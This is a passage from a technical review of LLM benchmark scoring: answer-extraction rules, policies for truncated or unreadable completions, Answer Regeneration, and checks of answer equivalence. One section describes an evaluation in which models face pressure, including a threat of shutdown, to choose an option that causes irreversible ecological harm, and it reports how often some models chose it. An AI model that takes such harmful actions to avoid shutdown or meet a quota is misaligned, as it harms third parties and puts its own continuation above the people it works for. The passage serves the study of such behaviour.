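A cascade tries its next rule only when the current one finds nothing, so it can't correct a rule that extracts the wrong text. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested a cascade that used a small trained classifier to judge the completion whenever their pattern failed to parse it. On open-ended mathematics, agreement with their reference labels was 87.3% with the pattern alone, 89.9% with the cascade, and 93.9% with the classifier run on every completion. On multiple-choice questions, the corresponding figures were 88.8%, 90.5% and 97.7%. Part of the remaining gap comes from the comparison step rather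 than extraction, but in both cases the fallback never ran on the completions involved.

Designers also differ on what a parser should do when it can't find an answer. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) report in *ABCD* that standard multiple-choice protocols pick an option at random, which marks about a quarter of the unreadable completions as correct on four-option questions. Their own parser chooses the option closest in meaning to the last sentence, though they found that it rarely needed this step. Other evaluators use a second language model. For example, the multilingual study asks a 7-billion-parameter model to extract the answer.

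*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) gives its judge model the question, the reference answer and the last 20 tokens of the output. This takes little compute, but the paper lists wordy conversational endings among the reasons its patterns fail, and such an ending could easily fill 20 tokens without containing the answer.

### Five rules, five models

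Jo and colleagues, most of them at the South Korean company NAVER Cloud, compared extraction rules on open-weight reasoning models. They tested Qwen3 models with 32, 14 and 8 billion parameters and two 8-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek, R1-Distill-Llama and R1-0528-Qwen3. They limited each completion to 4,096 tokens and marked it wrong if the rule found no answer.

Two of the five rules came from lm-evaluation-harness. The strict rule requires an exact phrase such as "The answer is", and the flexible rule looks for an option letter in brackets. Jo and colleagues widened each of these to make two more. Their broader phrase rule also accepts wordings such as "correct answer is" and "should be the answer", and their last-letter rule takes the last standalone capital letter from A to D. The fifth rule, "instructed", reads an answer field that the model is prompted to fill in.

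On GSM8K they adapted the rules to numbers and left out the last-letter rule. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Rule | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Flexible | 33.3 | 33.5 | 19.3 | 69.2 | 85.1 |
| Broader phrase | 89.6 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 63.1 | 83.4 |
| Instructed (different prompt) | 93.5 | 92.2 | 88.6 | 54.8 | 85.8 |

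R1-0528-Qwen3-8B beats Qwen3-32B by 52 points under the flexible rule but loses by 6 under the broader phrase rule. No single rule is best for every model, since R1-Distill-Llama scores highest with the flexible rule, which sharply lowers the Qwen3 scores.

The 19.3% for Qwen3-8B is odd, because Verma measured about 90% for the same model with a last-number rule. The cause is uncertain, because the two runs had different prompts and settings, and Jo and colleagues print only the multiple-choice versions of their patterns. One possible cause is that models often put a final formula between double dollar signs. A number pattern that allows dollar signs, so that it can match prices, may then return the closing pair instead of the number.

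MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question, shows a similar spread. Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% with the strict rule, 47.2% with the flexible rule, 52.6% with the instructed rule, 66.8% with the last-letter rule and 68.4% with the broader phrase rule. The harness's own rule for this benchmark gave 72.1%. All three Qwen3 models scored 47.1% or 47.2% with the flexible rule, which suggests that the rule capped their scores. Its printed pattern covers only the letters A to D, so it may have missed the later options.

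The ranking of the Qwen3 models on MMLU also depended on the rule:

| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8B | 32B | 14B |
| Flexible | 8B | 14B | 32B |
| Broader phrase | 14B | 32B | 8B |

With the best rule for each, the three models scored 82.1% (32B), 83.8% (14B) and 82.1% (8B), so the ranking changed among models with nearly equal scores. Jo and colleagues expected the largest model to score highest, and it did when they asked each model to state its answer again. Their expectation is reasonable, but it isn't independent evidence that the new ranking is right.

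The instructed rule isn't quite comparable with the others because its added instruction changes the prompt. The model then writes different text, so the score reflects both the new text and the new rule. Jo and colleagues report that small prompt changes, such as different option labels, made little difference, but they don't give a separate figure for this instruction.

In one of their examples, the rules gave different results on the same Qwen3-32B output. The strict rule found nothing. The broader phrase rule missed the final answer, which was wrapped in typesetting commands, and returned an answer from inside the reasoning, so these rules evidently searched the whole completion. The instructed rule found a box, but it held the option's text instead of its letter. The last-letter rule returned "C", which was a unit of measurement. Only the flexible rule returned the correct option.

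Truncation can't explain most of the spread on MMLU, because only 2.8–6.8% of completions there had unfinished reasoning. Extraction rules also don't explain every gap between published scores. The testing company Artificial Analysis reports 79.8% for Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro, but Jo and colleagues got 63.0% when they applied that company's extraction rules to their own outputs. They attribute the difference partly to prompts, and the 4,096-token limit may have contributed.

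### Where people and parsers disagree

A rule can raise a model's score by crediting answers the model never gave, so a higher score doesn't prove that the rule is more accurate. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared parsers with human labels. Without seeing the reference answers, four doctoral students read 1,000 outputs from eight models on a corrected version of MMLU and marked which option the model had chosen in each, or "no valid answer". Their labels were compared with the results of three methods: 18 patterns tried in order until one matched; the probabilities of the option letters as the first token; and xFinder, a pair of language models trained to extract answers.

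They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of outputs on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. The values below are multiplied by 100.

| Method | No format request | Reasoning, then "Answer: [label]" | Only "Answer: [label]" | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
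| Patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Option probabilities | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder (8B version) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another person | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

Two of these prompts requested the same answer line, but only one let the model reason first. With reasoning, the patterns' agreement with people was 13.6 points lower, while agreement between people barely changed. Some of the reasoning outputs had no answer to find. The annotators marked 29 of the 250 reasoning outputs as invalid, compared with 5 of the 250 that gave only an answer line. The invalid reasoning outputs most often contradicted themselves or ran into the 512-token limit.

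The choice of extractor can change whether reasoning appears to help. With patterns, Llama-2-7B scored 37.7% when it reasoned and 43.1% when it gave only the answer line, so reasoning seemed to lower its accuracy by more than 5 points. With xFinder, the scores were 43.7% and 43.3%. Llama-3.2-1B shows the same reversal, and for Mistral-7B a gap of 4.4 points shrinks to 0.1. The eight models had at most 8 billion parameters, and none was what is now called a reasoning model. Much longer outputs would probably cause more extraction errors with patterns, but the size of the increase can't be estimated from this study.

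xFinder has a fault of its own, because it sometimes answers the question itself. Molfese and colleagues gave it text that listed the options and stated that one was correct without saying which. The 8-billion-parameter version should have returned "no valid answer" every time, but with one such text it named an option in 58.9% of cases. Of those choices, 68.2% matched the reference, far above the 25% expected from guessing. An extractor like this can turn a non-answer into a correct answer.

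It also recognised only 1.9% of the outputs that the researchers altered so that the final letter contradicted the reasoning. This is a less serious weakness, because many evaluators would want the parser to return B if a model argues for Europe and then writes "Answer: B. Africa".

### How failure varies with model, size and benchmark

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report the most detailed failure rates. The table shows, for selected models and benchmarks, the percentage of outputs in which their pattern did not match the requested "Final answer" phrase.

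| Model | MMLU | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 34.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.1 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 50.0 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 2.3 | 12.5 | 18.9 | 47.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.6 | 25.2 | 1.2 | 18.5 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.9 | 7.4 | 25.4 | 92.1 | 100.0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 1.9 | 22.3 | 1.0 | 11.1 | 60.0 |
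| OLMo-3 32B | 1.6 | 51.1 | 1.3 | 15.8 | 80.0 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 94.1 | 83.0 | 6.3 | 54.1 | 70.0 |

Larger models usually follow the format better, but Llama-3 70B and OLMo-3 32B are exceptions. Compliance on one benchmark is also a poor predictor of compliance on another. EuroLLM 1.7B almost never produced an answer the parser could read on MMLU but nearly always did on GSM8K. Llama-3 70B followed the format almost perfectly on MMLU but failed to follow it on nine in ten MATH problems. A failure rate that high seems systematic, perhaps because the model ends its answers with a phrase the pattern doesn't cover.

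The AIME rates need more caution because the test has only 30 problems. Outputs were also limited to 2,048 tokens, so many probably stopped before the model reached its last line. The study doesn't separate these cases from completed answers in the wrong format.

A parsing failure lowers measured accuracy only if the missed answer was correct. Qwen-3 32B had a 50% failure rate on AIME 2024, which reduced its score by 6.7 points. Llama-3 70B had a 92.1% failure rate on MATH, which reduced its score by 71.5 points and caused most of its 16-place drop in the ranking.

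The language of the test also affects how often extraction fails. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) tested models in English and Korean with the same instruction to put the answer in a box. For Gemma-3-4B, extraction failed on 13.33% of the English responses and 97.99% of the Korean ones. The study originally counted all these failures as wrong answers, on the grounds that following the format partly reflects ability in the language.

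When the researchers rescored the Korean data with better extraction, though, the ranking hardly changed. The Spearman rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.99. This is compatible with the result from Jo and colleagues, because with the 16 models in this study, a correlation of 0.99 still leaves room for about three swaps between neighbours. A poor rule is therefore more likely to mislead someone choosing between two models with similar scores than someone sorting strong models from weak ones.

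### Strict rules, permissive rules and format requests

A strict rule rarely credits an answer the model didn't give, and its failures appear as missing answers, so an evaluator can count them and read the responses. But it can also miss correct answers, and in the tables above this loss ranges from nothing to almost the whole score. A strict rule suits a test where layout is part of the task, or a group of models that all follow the format.

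A permissive rule recovers answers that don't follow the requested format, which is the better aim when the claim is about mathematics or knowledge. But it also credits values that the model never gave as a final answer. Suppose 8% of completions on a four-option test contain no final answer, and the parser takes the last option letter in the text. If those letters are no better than chance, the score rises by 2 points. Numerical answers are less likely to match by chance, but the last number in unfinished work is often a result that the model was still checking.

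Permissive rules can lose correct answers too, as Verma's loosest rule did by matching numbers in the middle of the working.

The obvious remedy is to tell the model how to end its response. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared three prompts: one with no format request, one that asked the model to end with a "Final answer" line, and one that told it to write only that line. Average accuracy was 73.6%, 73.6% and 43.1% respectively on GSM8K, and 57.3%, 60.2% and 49.3% on MATH. Asking for a closing line did not lower average accuracy on either math test, but allowing only that line reduced it by up to 30 points, mainly because the model had no room to work through the problem. A reasoning model that does this work in a separate segment would probably lose less. On four reading-comprehension tests, even asking for a closing line lowered accuracy by 4 to 11 points, perhaps because the prompt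 also required an exact quotation from the passage.

Models don't always use the format they are asked for, however. Llama-3.1-8B used the requested marker in 1.6% of its GSM8K answers. A format that works well on one benchmark may also work poorly on another. In Jo and colleagues' tests, extracting answers by the instructed format gave Qwen3-32B its best GSM8K score of any extraction rule, but its MMLU-Pro score was 16 points lower than with the broader phrase rule.

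A sensible default for a reasoning model is to ask for a closing line, search only the answer segment and take the last match. Fallback rules can then search a short stretch at the end of the text. If the evaluator also records which rule produced each answer, as Qian and He did, readers can recompute the score without the fallbacks to see how many points depend on them.

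## Scoring completions that are cut off or contain no readable answer

An extraction rule can't find an answer that the model never stated. Generation may have stopped in the middle of the reasoning, or the model may have finished without choosing an option. The evaluator still has to decide how to score that question, and the choice can change the overall score by several points.

### Telling the cases apart

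Most servers label each completion with a finish reason, which records why generation stopped. "Length" means that the completion reached the token limit. "Stop" usually means that the model emitted its end-of-text token, which some programs call "eos". Many servers also return "stop" when the text matches a stop sequence, a string that the evaluator has set to end generation. The label narrows down the cause, and reading the last few lines of the text is usually enough to identify it.

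| What happened | Usual finish reason | How the text ends |
|---|---|---|
| The model ran out of room | length | reasoning that breaks off, often in mid-sentence |
| Endless repetition | length | the same phrase or character over and over |
| A stop sequence fired too early | stop | a sentence that breaks off where the stop string occurs |
| Refusal | stop, or a label of the provider's own | a complete reply that declines to answer |
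| Finished but unreadable | stop | a complete reply with no clear answer, or with one in an unexpected format |

The right fix for a cut-off completion depends on why it was cut off. Raising the token limit helps a model that needed more tokens to finish, but a model stuck in a loop will only repeat itself for longer. If a stop sequence ended the output early, the evaluator made the mistake, and changing the parser can't recover text that the server never generated.

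The old Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, had a stop sequence of this kind. In the Hugging Face discussion thread *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*, a user reported that generation on GSM8K ended at the first colon. One problem asked for the average of three typing speeds. The model found the third speed and wrote "we add the three speeds and divide by 3:", and the server stopped it there. The leaderboard marked this shortened response wrong. Without the stop sequence, the same model reached the correct answer, 52. A last-number rule would also have marked the shortened response wrong, because it would have extracted the 3 from "divide by 3".

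Many models put a colon before a calculation, so the rule penalised them for their punctuation. The maintainers replied that they had copied the GSM8K set-up from lm-evaluation-harness unchanged so that anyone could reproduce their results. The harness had since removed the colon from the rule, but the maintainers lacked the computing power to rerun more than 6,000 models, so they left correcting the misleading scores to the leaderboard's next version.

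Completions that finish normally can also lack an answer. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean exam benchmark with images, compared the ordinary and "thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL-32B and examined 25 questions that only the ordinary version got right. In 18 of them, the thinking version's reasoning was not obviously worse, but the model stopped before reaching a fully resolved final answer. The thinking version still scored higher overall on mathematics and statistics, at 49.9% against 43.9%.

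Truncation is harder to notice when the parser still returns a value. Rathva (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction*, gave 15 competition problems to three open-weight reasoning models with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Only 12 of the 45 runs finished on their own. In the others, the extracted answer was often an intermediate value. For example, on a problem whose answer is 797, the parser extracted 16,777,192 from QwQ-32B's unfinished work. On another problem, two models ran out of tokens one step before the answer, and the results still listed a confidence of 1.0 for the extracted values.

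Rathva attributes 8 of 11 errors to truncation (95% confidence interval 48% to 91%) and reports that 11 of the 12 finished runs were correct. The slides for this work contradict the second figure, because they describe a problem on which all three models finished and gave the same wrong answer. That makes at least three wrong finished runs instead of one. The exact share of errors caused by truncation is therefore unreliable, but Rathva's advice to report the finish reason is still sound, because the server already provides it and it is easy to save.

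### What each policy does to the score

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. The parser reads 700 answers that are right and 200 that are wrong, and finds no answer in the other 100 completions. With R right answers, W wrong ones, N missing ones and k options per question, three simple policies give these scores:

| Policy | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count missing answers as wrong | R / (R + W + N) | 70.0% |
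| Exclude them | R / (R + W) | 77.8% |
| Guess at random | (R + N/k) / (R + W + N) | 72.5% |

The completions are the same in all three rows, but each policy is equivalent to assuming that a different share of the 100 missing answers would have been right: none, 77.8%, or a quarter. The three counts show only that the model would have scored between 70.0% and 80.0% if it had answered all 100.

Counting missing answers as wrong is the right policy for claims about how a model performs under a stated output limit, because a user with the same limit would not have received an answer either. It is less suitable for claims about what the model can solve, because a low limit lowers the scores of models that reason at length.

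Replacing an unreadable answer with a random guess makes scores from generated answers comparable to scores from option probabilities, which always pick an option. MMLU-Pro's published protocol does this when two search patterns both fail to find an answer. The guess is correct for roughly one unreadable completion in ten, so an unreadable completion scores higher on average than a readable wrong answer. On a four-option test with the same rule, a model that answers some type of question correctly less than a quarter of the time would score higher on those questions if none of its completions were readable.

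Guessing also adds noise. In the example, the number of correct guesses has a standard deviation of about 4.3, so scoring the same completions twice can easily give results half a point apart. An evaluator who wants this policy can avoid the noise by adding N/k directly, as in the formula.

Under the remaining policies, the evaluator looks for more information about the missing answers by searching the unfinished reasoning, raising the length limit, or asking the model again. In the example, any of these could give a score from 70% to 80%.

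### Why exclusion flatters a model that runs out of room

Excluding a completion from scoring is reasonable when the failure has nothing to do with the model, such as a server crash. Excluding truncated completions is much harder to justify, because models tend to reach the token limit on hard questions.

Suppose that half of the 1,000 questions are easy and half are hard. The model gives 450 right answers and 50 wrong ones on the easy questions. On the hard ones, it gives 250 right answers and 150 wrong ones, and reaches the length limit on the other 100. Excluding the cut-off completions removes a fifth of the hard questions and none of the easy ones, so the 77.8% is the model's accuracy on an easier set of questions than the full test. If the model had also answered 62.5% of the excluded questions correctly, as it did the other hard ones, it would have scored 76.3%. Its score without the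 limit would probably be lower than that, because the questions that reached the limit were probably harder than the other hard ones.

Exclusion can also raise a model's score when more of its completions are cut off. If the same model reached the token limit on all 500 hard questions, its score would rise to 90%.

*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) found a pattern like this on MATH, whose problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. It counted the completions from three small models that lacked a readable pair of answer tags. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the failure rate was between 3.3% and 8.1% on levels 1 to 4 and 18.1% on level 5. The 0.5-billion model's rate varied less, from 12.9% on level 1 to 20.2% on level 5, and the 3-billion model failed on 13.3% of level 5. Excluding these completions would therefore make the test easier for all three models, but by different amounts.

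The outputs grew longer with difficulty, so the models had not simply stopped early. The paper infers that they lose control of the closing format under a heavy reasoning load. Their level-5 outputs averaged only about 400 tokens, far fewer than current reasoning models write, so the rates may not apply to those models. The link with difficulty probably does, because harder questions also bring them closer to their limit.

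Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* that accuracy should leave out responses whose answers can't be parsed. Their benchmark, LLMThinkBench, gives 53 models basic tasks such as adding, sorting and finding a median. Its parser looks first for the last boxed answer, then for answer markers and code output, and finally for numbers in the last lines. After checking 500 responses by hand, the researchers put the parser's failure rate at 1.3%. They divide the failures into contradictory answers (47%), answers buried in thousands of tokens without a marker (31%), and breakdowns such as endless repetition (22%). They call these "genuine model issues rather than parser limitations".

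This reason seems to support the opposite policy. If the model is at fault, the response is a failed attempt and should count as wrong. Exclusion would be easier to justify if the parser were at fault. At a failure rate of 1.3%, the choice matters little because it would move a score of 80% by about one point. But that rate is an average over many models. It also implies only six or seven failures in 500 responses, too few to produce the percentages in the breakdown, which must come from another sample.

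Exclusion is even riskier with this parser because it checks whether candidate answers are correct. According to the paper's description, it accepts a list on sorting tasks only if the list contains the original numbers in the correct order, and it accepts a value on division tasks only if the value is close to the true quotient. A wrong answer fails these checks, and the parser reports that it found no answer. If the scorer then excluded such responses, every model would score 100% on sorting. However, the paper's pseudocode adds every response to the denominator, so unreadable ones count as wrong. The two descriptions conflict, so a reader would have to check the released code to learn which policy produced the published scores.

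### Searching the unfinished reasoning

Jo and colleagues searched for answers in the MMLU completions that never closed their reasoning, using the extraction rule that had worked best for each model. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much the credited answers added to each model's overall score.

| Model | Unfinished | Of these: correct | Incorrect | No answer found | Points added |
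|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8% | 37.1% | 32.2% | 30.7% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.9% | 33.8% | 22.6% | 43.6% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.2% | 42.1% | 53.6% | 4.4% | 2.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.7% | 26.6% | 65.7% | 7.8% | 1.8 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 25.5% | 19.2% | 55.3% | 1.7 |

Much of the difference between the rows comes from the parsing rule. The best rule for Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Llama required only an option letter, and it nearly always matched one. The best rule for the other three models required a phrase such as "the answer is", which unfinished reasoning often lacks.

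The phrases were more informative than the letters. When the phrase rule found an answer, that answer was right in 54–60% of cases. The letters found in R1-Distill-Llama's unfinished reasoning were right in only 29% of cases, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, but the results would list each one as an answer the model gave.

Srivastava and colleagues report a similar weakness in their parser's last-resort method, which reads a number from the final lines. This method extracted a wrong answer in 8.7% of cases, compared with 0.3% for boxed answers. It handled 4.2% of responses but, on these figures, produced about a third of the false positives.

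### Raising the limit

If the finish reason is "length" and the text is not repeating itself, the obvious fix is to raise the token limit. Srivastava and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.2% when limited only by its context window, but 53.5% with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning-plus fell from 69.5% to 44.3%. Without the 1,024-token limit, the two models averaged 6,066 and 6,781 tokens per response.

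The 53.5% is surprisingly high, given that Phi-4-reasoning averaged about 1,013 of the 1,024 tokens allowed. Nearly all its responses must have reached the limit or come very close, so many of the credited answers probably came from unfinished text. This is plausible for basic arithmetic because the model often finds the result early and spends the remaining tokens checking it. In one of the paper's examples, it used 4,837 tokens to add eight numbers and went through the whole sum three times. A limit would reduce accuracy more on problems where the answer appears only at the end.

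A higher limit would have helped Jo and colleagues less, because most of their unfinished completions were stuck in repetition. An evaluator can find such loops by checking whether the last few hundred tokens just repeat one phrase.

A higher token limit can also change the kind of error without changing the score. Rathva gave QwQ-32B 8,192 tokens for the problem whose answer is 797, and this time the model finished with 505 tokens left. It gave 34 as its final answer even though its own check had shown that 34 was wrong. Both runs score 0, but only the longer one gives evidence of faulty reasoning. This is a single problem, so it doesn't show how often a higher limit turns a truncated completion into a correct one.

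Rerunning only the questions whose completions were cut off can introduce another bias. Most reasoning models sample their text at random, so a rerun gives the model a second attempt at those questions but not at the ones it answered wrongly. The evaluator can avoid this by saving the unfinished text and letting the model continue from there. The models in a comparison should also have the same final token limit, or the one with the higher limit has an advantage.

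### Extracting the choice in a separate call

An evaluator can also let the model finish its reasoning and then ask it, in a separate call, which answer it chose. Northen and Wang (2026) adopted this method in *Beyond the greenwash* after an extreme case of truncation. Their test presents decisions in which one option causes irreversible ecological harm, and adds pressure such as a quota or a threat to shut the model down. A parser still has to read which option the model picked, even though the test has no reference answers in the usual sense.

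The original procedure allowed 16 tokens for the choice. When Northen and Wang tested a wider range of models, such tight limits made about 95% of the responses from two reasoning models unreadable, because the models had used their tokens on reasoning. They then tried forcing a choice based on option probabilities, but this gave a usable choice in only 1% to 31% of cases on the worst-affected models.

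Their repair works as follows:

1. The model reasons to the end without the tight limit.
2. Another call asks for the chosen option in a fixed data format, which the evaluation program can read without searching through prose.
3. If that call fails, one follow-up question asks for the choice again.
4. The program records whether the choice came from the structured reply, from the follow-up, or from neither.

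The new method raised the share of usable responses to between 96% and 100% on every affected model. The main measure is 0 for a model that never picks the harmful option and 1 for one that always does. Two models that had scored 0.00 under the short limit scored 0.173 and 0.136 with the new method, so their apparently perfect scores came from how the test had collected their answers. On models that don't reason at length, the old and new methods agreed to within about 0.1, which is close enough to separate good models from bad ones but may be too imprecise to detect a modest difference between two models.

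The repair did not work for every model. In September 2026, Northen and Wang applied it to 11 open-weight models, with 240 items each. GLM-4.7-Flash gave a readable choice on 45% of the items, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 35% and Qwen3.6-27B on 25%. Northen and Wang withheld the results for these three because, they argued, a rate calculated from so few items does not measure the model. That seems better than excluding the unreadable items without comment, which would have produced three ordinary-looking scores.

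Their explanation for the missing choices is less convincing. No call to the server had returned an error, so they concluded that the models had failed to choose an option. But a server doesn't return an error when a completion reaches its token limit, which was 800 in this run. Models that reason at length could easily have reached the limit again, and the finish reasons would show whether they did.

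The record of methods shows that GLM-4.5-Air never gave a valid structured reply, but the follow-up question in step 3 recovered 236 of its 240 choices. Without that step, the test would have had no result for the model.

### Answer Regeneration

Jo and colleagues propose a similar method, Answer Regeneration, for tests with reference answers. It is meant to replace the extraction rules, so it applies to every completion, not only the unreadable ones.

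1. The model answers the question as usual, with its reasoning.
2. The evaluator builds a new prompt from the original question, everything the model wrote, and the word "Answer:".
3. The model continues this prompt with its reasoning mode switched off.
4. On a multiple-choice test, the evaluator compares the probabilities of the options and takes the highest. On other tests, the model writes a short answer, and a simple rule removes any typesetting commands around it.

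On MMLU, this beat the best extraction rule for every model, by 5.0 points for Qwen3-32B, 4.0 for R1-Distill-Llama, 3.1 for R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, and 1.2 each for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B. On MMLU-Pro, the gains over the harness's own rule ranged from 0.3 to 8.1 points. On GSM8K, four models gained between 1.5 and 6.8 points over their best rule, but Qwen3-8B dropped from 91.9% to 91.1%.

The method requires an additional call that processes the entire reasoning. Jo and colleagues also acknowledge that the regenerated answer sometimes differs from one the model had stated explicitly. In that case, the method scores an answer that a user would not have seen.

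### Does the extra call report the answer or work it out?

The extra call includes the question as well as the reasoning, so it could produce a new answer instead of extracting the one the model had reached. This is a realistic concern on MMLU, where the five models scored between 53.0% and 78.4% on the same questions without any reasoning. If a completion contains no answer, the extra call can still supply one, and it will often be correct.

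Jo and colleagues ran a test that bears on this. They kept each model's reasoning but had other models carry out the extra call. Three of these were very small: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. Models of this size know far less than the ones under test, so if the gains came from solving the questions again, most of them should have disappeared. These are the MMLU accuracies in per cent:

| Model that reasoned | No reasoning | Best rule | Extra call by the same model | By the three small models | By Qwen3-8B, 14B and 32B |
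|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78.4 | 82.1 | 87.1 | 86.3–86.9 | 87.1–87.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.7 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 84.4–84.9 | 85.0–85.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2 | 82.1 | 83.3 | 81.8–82.5 | 83.1–83.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.0 | 64.8 | 68.8 | 67.5–68.9 | 71.2–72.5 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 66.2 | 77.6 | 80.7 | 79.6–80.3 | 81.6–82.6 |

For Qwen3-32B, the small models kept at least 4.2 of the 5.0 points, so most of the gain came from reading answers that the rules had missed. The extra call could have gained at most 1.8 points by answering unfinished completions, because only 2.8% of this model's completions were unfinished and the best rule had already credited more than a third of those.

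The evidence is weaker for the other models. With Qwen3-8B's reasoning, the small models did about as well as the best rule, so Qwen3-8B's gain of 1.2 points may come more from the extra call adding knowledge than from better reading. R1-0528-Qwen3-8B gained 3.1 points, but the best rule found no answer in more than half of its unfinished completions, which make up 3.8% of all its outputs. The extra call always picks an option, so blind guesses on those completions alone would add about 0.9 points.

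R1-Distill-Llama gives the clearest sign that the extra call can add knowledge. It scored 68.8% when it made the extra call itself, about the same when the small models made it, and between 71.2% and 72.5% when the larger Qwen3 models did. The larger models may be better at following muddled reasoning, but it is at least as likely that they corrected some of the mistakes in it. In that case, the additional 2.4 to 3.7 points would reflect Qwen3's ability instead of R1-Distill-Llama's. Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model for both calls, which prevents this but doesn't stop a model from answering a question that its own reasoning had left open.

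Using a different model for the extra call can also lose answers. When R1-0528-Qwen3-8B made the extra call for Qwen3-14B, the score was 81.0%, 2.8 points below the best rule.

Jo and colleagues also checked the method directly. They took 300 MMLU completions on which the rule and the extra call disagreed, and labelled by hand the answer that the reasoning supported. The extra call matched these labels much more often than the rule did. This is better evidence than a higher score, but the comparison leaves out completions that gave no definite answer or named several options, which is where the extra call is most likely to supply an answer of its own.

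Answer Regeneration is therefore easier to justify for finished completions than for truncated ones. An evaluator can make the extra call only for the finished completions and report the number of truncated ones separately. Allowing the model to reply that the text contains no answer may also help, although xFinder had that option and did not reliably use it.

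## Comparing the extracted answer with the reference

A completion can score 0 even when the parser extracts the model's answer exactly. Benchmarks usually store one way of writing each answer, so the verifier has to check whether the model's version means the same thing. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, this step caused nearly all of Qwen-3 32B's losses on multiple-choice questions.

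A verifier that only checks whether two strings are identical rejects every pair in this table, although each pair matches:

| Extracted answer | Reference | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| `\frac{1}{2}.` | `\frac{1}{2}` | a step that deletes the full stop |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | conversion to numbers |
| x² + 2x + 1 | (x + 1)² | algebra |
| Mitochondrion | B | the question's list of options |
| 180 minutes | 3 hours | unit conversion |
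| 90° | 0.5π | the knowledge that the answer is an angle |

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the last two pairs as examples of answers that hand-written rules may reject. On multiple-choice tests, a frequent problem is that the model answers with an option's text instead of its letter, as in the Qwen3-32B output that Jo and colleagues show. The `\text{}` command around the answer in that output can make a comparison fail even against the option's exact wording. A verifier can look the text up in the list of options, but it should require the whole option to match. If the options are "an increase" and "not an increase", a search for "an increase" finds it in both.

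### From strings to algebra

Rule-based verifiers often try a fast comparison first and a slower one if it fails. The fastest is to normalise both strings and check whether they are identical. AG2's *is_equiv* documents a function from the MATH benchmark's code that ignores superfluous LaTeX (the typesetting language in which models write formulas) and differences in the formatting of units, fractions and square roots. Similar code in ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* deletes a leading "x =", a trailing ".0", all spaces and an outer pair of brackets, and repairs the notation of fractions and roots.

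These edits can also damage an answer. Deleting the outer brackets turns `(a+5)(b+2)` into `a+5)(b+2`. This is harmless if the reference is edited the same way and the program compares strings, but an algebra program couldn't parse the result. The code also replaces "infinity" with `\infty` and then replaces "inf" with `\infty`, which alters the output of the first replacement. Lowercase "infinity" therefore becomes `\\inftyty` while "inf" becomes `\infty`, so the two don't match as strings.

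If the strings differ, the verifier can parse both into symbolic expressions, usually with SymPy, a free algebra library. It can compare their numerical values, or subtract one from the other and try to simplify the difference to zero. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists ways the leaderboard's old evaluator failed at these steps. It parsed the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0, and it couldn't parse intervals, matrices or "100%". Even when it could parse both answers, it rejected 0.333333 for 1/3 and "k = 1" for 1.

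Hugging Face switched to its own library, Math-Verify, and re-scored all 3,751 models on 1,324 hard MATH problems. The average score rose by 4.66 points. Better comparison explains only part of the increase, because the old evaluator also failed to extract boxed answers. Scores almost tripled for DeepSeek's models, which usually box their answers.

Symbolic equivalence checks can also accept too much, since an expression can equal the reference without answering the question. If the task is to expand (x + 1)², a model that repeats "(x + 1)²" passes the check. Language models used as judges can have the same problem. The judge in *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (2025) is given two expressions without the question, and its instructions list 3245/5 and 649 as a match, so it would accept "3245/5" even if the question was to work out that division.

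### How close is close enough

Decimals need a tolerance, because a model may round. STACK, a system for marking students' mathematics, defines the two usual kinds. For a submitted answer s, a reference t and a tolerance ε:

relative: |s − t| ≤ ε·|t|

absolute: |s − t| < ε

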